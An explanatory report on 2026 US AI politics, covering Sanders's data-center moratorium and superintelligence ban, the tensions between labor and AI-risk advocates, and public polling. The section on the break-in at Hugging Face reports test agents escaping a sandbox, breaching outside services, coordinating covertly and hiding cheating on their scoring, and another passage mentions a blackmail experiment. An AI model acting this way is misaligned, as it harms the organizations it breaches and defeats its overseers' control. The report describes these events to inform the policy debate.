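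Individual AI-risk advocates were divided. At the San Francisco protest, four days before the bill's announcement, Michaël Trazzi and others were excited that "we have Bernie on our side". Other advocates doubted that a construction halt would slow AI much, or worried that it would turn safety into a left-wing cause. WilliamKiely, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI-risk advocates, objected more narrowly to Sanders's use of a line from the 2023 pause letter to justify the bill. In that line, the signers said that governments should "institute a moratorium" if companies would not pause, but they meant a moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and did not mention buildings.

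Purser shared the worry about partisanship but thought a moratorium led by progressives might also push Republicans to think harder about AI governance, since most of them had gone along with the Trump administration's approach.

AI-risk advocates had less to like in the House sponsor's announcement than in Sanders's, because it contained much less about extinction. In March, Sanders's office had said that the bill would stop companies from releasing products that threaten working families, privacy, civil rights "and the future of humanity". In June, Ocasio-Cortez's office repeated the sentence almost word for word but replaced its ending with "long-term economic and social stability". It also dropped a line about a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet". Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of the "existential harm AI poses to our society", but that phrase may not refer to extinction.

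### The London march

On February 28, a few days before FLI published its declaration, PauseAI held a march in London with Pull the Plug and other groups from the left that focus on the harm AI already does (PauseAI, 2026). PauseAI wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to say they supported a global pause in principle. A former story editor in the film industry and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion had started Pull the Plug a few months earlier, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. The crowd walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google, then sat down in small groups to discuss their worries.

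Transformer saw early signs of a mass movement and quoted one explanation of what united the marchers: "We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), by a volunteer who marched, is equally favorable. The volunteer wrote that people "were asking for a pause," that the placards weren't against technology, and that the crowd numbered in the thousands. But PauseAI's own UK organizers counted about 300, and others who were there made similar estimates.

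Phil Hazelden, the programmer Understanding AI had quoted on the "generic lefty" speeches, wanted a global pause but expected AI to be good for humanity apart from the danger of extinction. Hazelden disliked hearing speakers attack monopolies and nuclear-powered data centers. Hazelden thought allies should be able to work together despite deep disagreements, but did not feel the other group had tried to cooperate.

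Someone on the other side who heard the same speeches also thought the opposing camp had dominated. That person's account, *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, complains of too much "Doomer anti AGI rhetoric" and too much praise for AI as a transformative technology, and calls this "the worst possible popular front". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental work.)

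Hazelden may have been uncomfortable partly because PauseAI was outnumbered. One PauseAI supporter guessed from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three times as many people as PauseAI. When a small group marches with a larger one, the larger group supplies most of the speakers and chants. AI-risk advocates would face the same problem on a much bigger scale if they allied with American unions, which have millions of members.

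The discussions afterwards went better. At Hazelden's table, three people were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things, and the conversation was friendly. But the summaries put extinction first in a long list of concerns, and one table reported that everyone agreed only on the right to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp. PauseAI's organizers still considered the march a great success. Supporters had decided that working with the left was worth some discomfort, but after the march they debated details such as whether to stop using the word "techbro", which some thought put off people they needed.

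The march is limited evidence about the United States. None of its main organizers was a union, and two unhappy participants cannot be taken to represent 300 people. But it illustrates how easily a shared slogan can attract people who then dislike each other's company.

### Rival candidates

American AI-risk advocates also spent money against one of Sanders's candidates. In the Democratic primary for North Carolina's fourth congressional district, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, who was challenging Representative Valerie Foushee. A super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) led by Brad Carson, a prominent AI safety advocate, backed Foushee. Foushee won narrowly on March 3, the day before FLI published its declaration of unity.

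Carson has also led Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the letter with the AFL-CIO in April. His network could therefore work with unions while opposing the Sanders wing of the party. Unions regularly do the same, and it doesn't have to ruin a relationship. But signing a letter takes little commitment, and a politician's supporters remember who spent what in a close primary. If AI-risk money did help to defeat Allam, some of her supporters will have wondered why they should join its donors in a campaign.

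The San Francisco primary for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress posed a different problem, because voters who liked both SB 1047 and the moratorium had to choose between candidates with ties to each. Wiener had written SB 1047, which united the actors' union with AI-risk advocates. One of his opponents, Saikat Chakrabarti, had been chief of staff to Ocasio-Cortez, the House sponsor of the moratorium.

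Allam and Chakrabarti were challenging more established Democrats from the left, and progressives would have supported them whatever the candidates thought about superintelligence, so neither contest was a referendum on AI. The races do show that the two camps choose politicians differently. AI-risk donors look for legislators who will pass safety rules, who are often well-connected moderates, while Sanders looks for people who want to change who holds power in the party.

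### The labor left's case against extinction talk

Some of the harshest criticism of the April panel came from people who share Sanders's view of the technology industry. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, host a podcast about AI hype. On May 4, they and Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University, watched clips of the panel. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) were dismayed that a longtime champion of workers had come to believe the "doomers", a hostile name for people who warn that AI could cause extinction.

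Their most serious argument is about responsibility. Maréchal pointed out that in discussions of nuclear weapons, everyone understands that humans build the bombs and decide whether to use them. She thought Sanders and his guests on the panel treated AI itself as the actor, which excused the people who build it, deploy it and profit from it. Hanna added that somebody always decides to connect an AI system to a power grid or a government office, and that if this goes badly, people should ask who made the decision.

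The warning is good, but it doesn't fit the panel very well. Sanders said that "the richest, most powerful people in the world" were building a runaway train, and Krueger said that companies were making their systems autonomous on purpose. Bender acknowledged that Krueger seemed to hold the companies accountable, and suspected that this was how AI-risk advocates had won Sanders over. The declaration they had signed in March goes further. Its seven principles on the responsibility of AI companies include criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a longtime critic of the industry's power, endorsed it, so concern about corporate accountability does not have to keep people out of such a coalition.

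The second argument is that extinction warnings repeat the industry's advertising. AI companies want customers and investors to believe that their machines will soon do everything people can do, and Krueger told the Senate audience much the same. Maréchal said that no machine could do her job, which consists largely of mentoring colleagues, negotiating, and working out what will persuade a particular reader. She thought Silicon Valley was presenting the replacement of labor as wonderful and terrifying, but above all as pointless to oppose. Unions have good reason to resist that message, because workers who expect to become obsolete soon may settle for whatever their employer offers.

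The argument depends on the technology being much weaker than the companies say, and that claim has become harder to maintain. Krueger said on the panel that leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code and were trying to automate their research. "That's bullshit," Hanna replied. Anthropic has since reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. Bender's view that superintelligence is "never gonna happen" could still be right, but the labor left would be unwise to build its strategy on it. Even without superintelligence, a programmers' union would need to take the 90% figure seriously.

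Bender had a stronger argument about the blackmail experiment, which she called interactive fiction because the executive and the affair were invented. But an agent with access to a company's actual email could send the same threat, which is why people run such tests. Hanna also doubted that high scores on coding benchmarks carry over to ordinary work. Her doubt is reasonable for tests whose answers may have leaked into the training data, but it does not apply to code that a company has put into use.

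Maréchal's third objection was to the alliance itself, which she called the "enemy of my enemy is my friend fallacy." Sanders dislikes the technology billionaires and AI-risk advocates are fighting some of them, she argued, so progressives in Washington assume they are on the same side. She thought money made the mistake more tempting, because effective altruists were paying for fellowships, think tanks and congressional campaigns. The Foushee race lends some support to her suspicion, as does FLI's plan to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign for AI rules in five states. Unions have members and long experience of strikes, but an organization with that much money could easily end up setting the priorities of any alliance it joined.

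Maréchal had also gone to Sanders's press conference with the union leaders in April. She thought the leaders had "really nailed it" and that Sanders was right about labor. A few phrases about runaway AI in his opening statement annoyed her, but she stayed and praised the event. Merchant had said that Sanders's comments on extinction were alienating some of the labor left. Maréchal's reaction suggests that people can find those comments ridiculous and still support the rest of his program. However, none of the three speakers represents a union, and their contempt for Sanders's guests would make it hard for the two groups to share a platform.

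### Whether extinction warnings distract people

Much of this anger comes from a belief that attention is limited, so time spent on imaginary machines is taken from real victims. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentions data centers and labor only in passing and then "focuses primarily on the doomerism".

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from the harm AI does now in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read news headlines about AI catastrophe, others about present harms such as bias, and others about AI's benefits. All were then asked how worried they were about various risks.

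Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they saw. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. A new fear apparently doesn't have to displace an old one, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to talk about both jobs and extinction in the same speech.

But reading a few headlines and worrying about them takes little time, while organizations have to choose where to put their limited staff and time. A union with two lobbyists in Washington can't send them to every hearing, and a senator who spends an evening on superintelligence can't spend it on warehouse workers. The experiments can't show how such organizations divide their time, or whether an activist who finds extinction talk absurd will quit the campaign. They rule out only the simplest version of the complaint,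 that voters who hear about extinction risk from AI stop caring about their jobs.

For organizations, the few hints in the record up to mid-2026 mostly go against the complaint. Sanders devoted more of his February Senate speech to jobs than to any other subject, and he held his event with the unions before the one with the researchers. After the AFL-CIO's technology arm signed a declaration that included a ban on superintelligence, the federation kept demanding the same workplace protections as before. Even Bender's example of undue attention is modest. To rebut Sanders's claim that the Senate had never seriously discussed the threat, she cited the AI forums that Senator Chuck Schumer held for his colleagues, but only one of the nine was devoted to that threat.

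## From data centers to a ban on superintelligence, June to September 2026

In March, Sanders wanted Congress to stop data-center construction, and by September he also wanted it to stop companies from developing their most advanced models and to ban superintelligence permanently. He kept the data-center bill and added two others, one about who owns AI companies and one about what those companies may build.

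### A public fund and a House bill

In June Sanders proposed that the government take half the stock of every large AI company and put it into a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund a country owns on behalf of its citizens. Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would hand over the shares as a one-time tax, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*. Seven commissioners would oversee the fund, which would pay Americans a 5% dividend every year.

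A company with 100 million shares could comply by issuing another 100 million to the government. An investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. If the company later issued 10 million more shares, perhaps to pay its staff, 5 million of them would go to the government, so the public would keep its half.

Unions had asked for a share of the gains from AI, and this tax would provide a very large one. But Axios listed several practical problems. The tax would also cover data centers, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, so it would reach far beyond OpenAI and Anthropic to companies such as Amazon and Nvidia. These companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest of their business, which gets harder as they put AI into more of their products. The shareholders who lost half their stake could include public pension funds, so some AFSCME members might pay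 for their dividend out of their own retirement savings.

The dividend would also be hard to finance, because the fund could not sell its shares. If its holdings were worth $1 trillion, a 5% dividend would cost $50 billion a year, or about $150 for each American. The money would presumably have to come from the companies' own dividends, and fast-growing technology companies usually pay small ones or none. The government could use its shareholder votes to demand larger ones, but that would leave the companies less to spend on chips and research.

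Some AI-risk advocates might welcome that, but the plan should worry them because a government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money if it stopped the company from releasing its best model. Citizens who received the dividend might lose money too. Public ownership therefore fits a policy of sharing AI's profits better than a policy of halting its development.

On June 24 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the data-center moratorium. Her office named nine cosponsors, all Democrats, including Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Terri Sewell of Alabama. Greg Casar, who would soon lead the House side of the superintelligence ban, was not a cosponsor. Ocasio-Cortez argued mostly from harms people could already see, such as government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills.

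### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also got into four other online services, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Common Dreams, citing The Washington Post, reported that the agents communicated on their own message board and that OpenAI worked out what they had done only after the attack ended.

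METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how their test was scored.

The incident resembles the danger David Krueger had described to Sanders in April, though it is far from a plan to seize power. It is strong evidence that a leading company could not keep its agents inside a test, but much weaker evidence that a future system would try to wipe out humanity.

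The Hugging Face breach also gave Sanders a better answer to his critics on the labor left. Emily Bender had called the blackmail experiment interactive fiction, but this breach affected a real company. Anyone who wanted to know which people were responsible could point to OpenAI, which built the agents and ran the test. The breach took nearly two weeks to discover, according to Sanders's office. An activist who thought talk of extinction was hype could still find this outrageous.

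Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents. Claude models had reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms and accessed three organizations' systems without permission. A Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. Sanders's office counted all of these as AI "escaping human control", which describes the Meta case loosely, since the model did not have to break out of anything. His office also quoted some of the OpenAI agents' messages, including the unsettling line "We should obey collective". METR's findings are a better guide to what the agents were doing than a few messages picked for a press release.

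On July 23, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a milder bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced AI to remain able to slow down or shut off their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Companies could keep developing better models under the bill until an emergency arose.

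### The letter to three chief executives

On August 10, Sanders wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. "In the interest of humanity, stand by your words. Pause AI development," he told them, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*. He wrote that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not.

The letter relied on the companies' own promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause or delay new models if the technology advanced faster than its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta had made similar promises in 2025. But these promises are conditional, and each company decides whether its own condition has been met. OpenAI, for example, could reply that it had fixed the fault that let its agents out and could operate its models safely again.

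OpenAI had just slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because its own tests could not rule out critical hacking abilities. It released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the letter.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a petition asking Washington to help build an international mechanism for controlling the pace of AI development. They thought no company could risk slowing down alone. The protesters in San Francisco had reasoned the same way in March. Sanders, however, asked three companies to stop regardless of what Google, xAI or their Chinese competitors did.

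His demand was now an AI pause in the strict sense. The companies could have obeyed him and kept building data centers.

### What the Democratic hopefuls said

Axios then asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 whether they supported Sanders's call to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Otterbein and Thompson (2026) report in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* that none embraced a halt and only one answered the question directly. About half did not respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg.

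The closest thing to criticism came from Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, who asked, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He said the country should use the time to plan how to meet its energy needs, although Sanders had written about machines that escape control.

Data centers were easier to discuss. Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna were the only possible candidates who had expressed support, "to varying degrees", for a pause in building them. This was a shift for Khanna, who had not wanted a moratorium in February. Others took tough positions short of a moratorium. Senator Mark Kelly's spokesperson said that communities should not have to accept data centers they don't want, and Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker pointed to a bill that would make data centers pay their own energy costs.

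A senator who ignores a reporter's question may oppose a halt, or may be waiting to see whether it becomes popular. But almost nobody attacked the idea either, which suggests that the candidates saw some risk in opposing it. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thought their caution was a mistake because Vice President JD Vance could endorse a data-center moratorium first.

By late September, some of the hopefuls had backed regulation but not a halt. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Newsom ordered California to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

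### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on September 3. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Only a short summary was available until September 23, when the two introduced the bill and published its text.

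The bill still had no number that day. It is now H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate, according to Food & Water Watch's petition *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Reports of its introduction named no congressional backers except Sanders and Casar. In December, Sanders was still asking the Senate for both the pause and the ban, as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

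The pause would start immediately and cover advanced AI, which the bill's section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more calculations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That is a hundredth of the octillion that Sanders mentioned in the Senate in February. Colossus 2 could do 10^25 calculations in about five hours, while a company with 10,000 H100 chips would need about a month at the same efficiency. The threshold would therefore affect many more developers than the few that own giant data centers, though most businesses that use AI would stay far below it.

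A limit on calculations is easy to check but goes out of date. If better methods let a company train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, a system that once took 5 × 10^25 calculations would take 5 × 10^24, and the pause would no longer apply to it.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This condition is more realistic than the eight in the March bill, but it would give the president a lot of influence. Donald Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", could appoint people who would write weak rules quickly. The Senate could also prolong the pause for years by refusing to confirm the department's leaders.

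After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring a shutdown command. Such monitoring would fill a gap in the March bill, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before a pre-release review would have taken place.

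A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means it would have to dissolve and could never do business again. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compared to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The United States would also seek agreements with other countries, use export controls and coordinate with allies to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Sanders compared this to Ronald Reagan's arms talks with the Soviet Union. But the pause at home would not wait for a treaty, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to that.

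### Whether the ban would cover existing models

Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave two definitions, and a system that met either would be illegal. The first covered systems that had, or could easily be modified to have, abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covered systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

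Because of the word "match", the first definition would cover AGI (human-level AI) as well as superintelligence. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar proposed would apply to Astra.

They narrowed the definition before introducing the bill. Stan reports that, to meet it, a system now has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence, but much still depends on which humans and which tasks the department chooses. Suppose the department tested a model that beat a typical adult in nine out of ten fields but the leading specialists in only three. The model would be illegal only if the department compared it with the typical adult. Current models would do well against a typical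 adult in most kinds of written work, so a strict regulator could conclude that some are already superintelligent.

The second definition raises a different problem, because nobody could safely test directly whether a system can disempower humanity. The department would have to infer the answer from narrower tests of skills such as hacking.

Existing models are most exposed to another part of the bill. Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call. These include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, and to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Axios noted that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in July, which looks like deception. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which would be a much milder rule than a ban. If Casar meant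 the ban literally, companies would have to remove the ability to deceive from their current models or withdraw them.

Supporters answer complaints about vagueness with an argument from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. According to a citizen's petition, Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he has pointed out that laws often regulate categories whose limits only experts can judge, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a good argument for giving a regulator discretion, but a weaker one for 20-year prison terms. An engineer may not know whether a system counts as superintelligent until it is finished, and the threat of prison could discourage the engineer from testing it to find out.

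### The arguments over the bill

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, responded to the September 3 announcement by calling a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower prices. He argued that the benefits were already real while many of the worst risks were speculative, and that safety research should continue alongside development. He also expected China to keep developing AI regardless and gain a decisive lead (ITIF, 2026).

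Castro exaggerated the scope of the bill. Companies could keep improving systems below the threshold, and Casar said he was excited about medical uses of AI. Castro was right that the risk of extinction is speculative, but the break-in at Hugging Face six weeks earlier had shown that companies can lose control of their agents. His objection about China is harder to answer. Sanders has a plan for a treaty but no way to make China sign one, and American companies would have to stop in the meantime.

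The sponsors mostly argued that AI companies should not set their own limits. Casar said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk, and that the most advanced AI was less regulated than a food truck. The sponsors could also quote Altman, who had said in an interview that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security". OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the idea of giving the government some way to slow the industry down, according to a Washington Post passage quoted in Common Dreams.

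That is far from supporting this bill, and the companies could choose milder proposals. On September 3, Democrat Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Republican Mike Lawler of New York introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the Sanders bill unlikely to pass, since the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree even on much weaker rules.

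### What the new bill offers each group

Nat Purser had complained in Asterisk that Sanders tied AI safety to electricity costs and job losses. The September bill largely separates them.

| | Data-center bill (March) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop at once | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Developing models above 10^25 calculations |
| Would stop permanently | Nothing | Superintelligence |
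| Who ends the halt | Congress | A new federal department |
| Terms for workers | Protection from displacement, shared wealth, union construction jobs | None in the sponsors' summary |

The building trades have less to fear from the pause, since electricians could still wire data centers the day after it became law. It is less clear how long that work would last. If a company planned ten buildings, four for training and six for serving customers, the pause would remove the immediate reason to build the four for training. The company might use them to serve customers instead, or finish them anyway so that it could start training as soon as the pause ended. If the pause dragged on, investors would probably hesitate to pay for more.

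So the trades would risk a smaller and later loss than under the moratorium. They still had little reason to trust Sanders, who had not withdrawn the moratorium. Five construction unions also joined an alliance that September with OpenAI, a company whose most advanced work Sanders wanted to halt.

Other unions got less from the new bill than from the old one. A teacher or nurse might support a ban on superintelligence as a citizen, but the bill's summary contains nothing about pay, layoffs or AI at work that a union could show its members. The June fund would share the wealth, but Sanders had put it in a separate bill, so a union could back the fund and ignore the ban, while an AI-risk group could do the reverse. Separate bills are easier to explain and perhaps to pass, but they give the two sides less reason to help each other.

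Neither Cappelletti nor Roll Call named a union or an AI-risk organization among the bill's endorsers. The American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA had both signed the Pro-Human declaration in March, but its ban was conditional. Endorsing Sanders's permanent ban would commit the two unions to more.

The supporters Cappelletti did name were employees of AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Michaël Trazzi and the San Francisco protesters had tried to win over employees like these in March. But an engineer who signs does not commit their employer, and brings in far fewer voters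 than a union would.

The ban was Sanders's most direct response yet to AI-risk advocates' concerns, but at least one group that shared those concerns, the Alliance for Secure AI, thought it went too far. The Alliance credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach". He shared the sponsors' interest in a treaty, having called earlier that month for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

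Sanders also looked for allies on the right. On September 15 he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation, and that week he attended an AI conference alongside Steve Bannon. Bannon's support might help with Republicans but could be awkward for unions that had accused the Trump administration of doing the bidding of "tech oligarchs".

The environmentalists who had given Sanders his original policy also came to support his new one. Food & Water Watch's December 2025 letter had not mentioned loss of control over AI, but by late November 2026 the group was petitioning for the superintelligence ban, arguing that top AI scientists saw a greater than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

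## State limits, polls and the November 2026 elections

While Sanders asked Congress for a national halt, states and towns imposed their own. By the time New York acted in July, lawmakers around the country had filed more than 300 bills about data centers, according to the law firm Linklaters's *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026).

### New York's moratorium

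On June 4, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on certain permits for large data centers. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, issued an executive order imposing the country's first statewide moratorium.

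Hochul's order applies to data centers that use, or could use, at least 50 megawatts. For a year, the state's environmental agency will stop reviewing incomplete applications to build or expand them, while another department studies their effects (Beveridge & Diamond, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). A developer that already has its permits can presumably keep building. Sanders's March bill would go much further, since it would stop half-finished projects and has no end date.

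By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, almost a third of the capacity operating in all of North America at the end of 2025. Developers often request power for sites they never build, so Hochul's order will stop much less than 12 gigawatts. Izaguirre's *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* (2026), the Associated Press report on the order, suggests in its headline that she had little to ban, but the order will probably stop more than that implies.

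An industry is also easier to halt before it arrives. Few New York electricians were depending on data centers for their next job, whereas unions in Virginia, which has far more data centers, defended the industry's tax break. And the order does not limit AI itself, so a company that can't build near Buffalo can train the same model in Ohio or Texas.

### Data centers near home

Kai Williams's April argument started from an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between February 27 and March 3. In that poll, 57% said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34% said the opposite (NBC News, 2026). Only Iran and the Democratic Party had worse ratings than AI (Fortune, 2026). Eight months later the Democrats won both houses of Congress, so a bad rating is a poor guide to what voters will do.

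Those questions were also about feelings rather than policy. To judge support for Sanders's proposals, we need to know separately whether people object to a data center near their home, want to stop building data centers nationwide, want an AI pause, and want to ban superintelligence, because someone could hold any one of these views without the others.

Pollsters have asked most often about local data centers. In a Gallup poll conducted between March 2 and 18, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area and 27% favored it (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026). A survey of 1,330 adult citizens at about the same time found only 49% opposed and 21% in favor (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026).

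Among people who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's. The overall results look further apart because Annenberg reported 30% as neutral, while Gallup's four answers ran from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose" with no neutral option.

Opposition then grew quickly. When Annenberg repeated its survey between June 16 and July 19, 61% of 1,320 people were opposed (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 2026). Heatmap has asked the same question four times. Voters were evenly split in August 2025, 51% were opposed by February 2026, and three-quarters of a sample of 2,045 were opposed by August 2026 (NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*, 2026).

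Republicans had turned against data centers too. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, majorities of both parties opposed new ones in their area. Many of President Trump's own voters live in communities that block data centers, but he accused those communities of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

By contrast, a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs, found that 38% of voters would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose it (Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash*, 2026). Milltown surveyed 6,872 registered voters in May, according to Particle.news' *Half of Voters Support a Temporary Moratorium on New Data‑Center Construction*. But in the same poll, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers, 16% opposed it and 27%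 were neutral, KFGO reported.

### A moratorium or rules?

*Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?* (Becker and Sagatelova, 2026), a March memo for the think tank Third Way, argued that a national moratorium had little support outside Washington. Heatmap has since found, however, that a majority of Americans support a nationwide halt to new data centers. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building them, as cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

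But support drops sharply when pollsters offer an alternative. In July, Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters which of two policies they preferred. "Clear rules", with transparency, community input and protection against higher bills, got 57%, while a moratorium "halting the construction of all new data centers" got 23% (ARI's *Data Center National Polling*, 2026).

Both kinds of result can be right, since someone who would accept a halt may still prefer rules. The July question also favored the rules, because it listed their benefits but gave no reason for the moratorium and didn't say the halt might be temporary. Sanders proposes to halt construction until Congress has written rules, but the question presented a halt and rules as alternatives.

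The poll's sponsor, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is one of the AI-risk groups that signed the April labor letter to Congress. It presented the result under the heading "Voters choose guardrails over moratoriums". On data centers, ARI was therefore closer to the AFL-CIO, which also wanted rules without a halt, than to Sanders.

### Slowing AI itself

Support for slowing AI does not depend on views of data centers. AP-NORC, a polling center run by The Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

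People who think AI is moving too fast may want a pause, safety tests, or just fewer chatbots in schools. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, was that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Support for a pause looked stronger in 2025, when just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate one on advanced AI "until safety is proven" (Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis*, 2025). But FLI campaigns for that kind of policy, and the quoted phrase makes it awkward to say no.

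FLI's February poll is still the best evidence on public support for a superintelligence ban. In it, 69% of likely voters agreed with a conditional ban, while Sanders and Casar want a permanent one. Giella reports that a more recent Politico poll found about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But people accept many risks when they expect something in return, and Politico's result doesn't measure what they would give up to reduce this one.

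AP-NORC also asked what the government's priorities should be. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Linley Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). If 80% rated each that highly, at least 60% did so for both. This is encouraging for Sanders because most Americans already share the main concerns of both AI-risk advocates and unions, even if the organizations have trouble working together.

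Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on those two priorities but disagreed more about protecting the environment and competing with other countries. Sanders therefore improved his chances of winning over Republican voters by focusing the September bill on control of AI and dropping the March bill's climate conditions.

Party loyalties on AI were also weaker than on most subjects. In Annenberg's first survey, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about as well as Trump. On immigration, the figures were 7% and 6%. AI safety had apparently not yet become the left-wing cause that some AI-risk advocates feared Sanders would make it.

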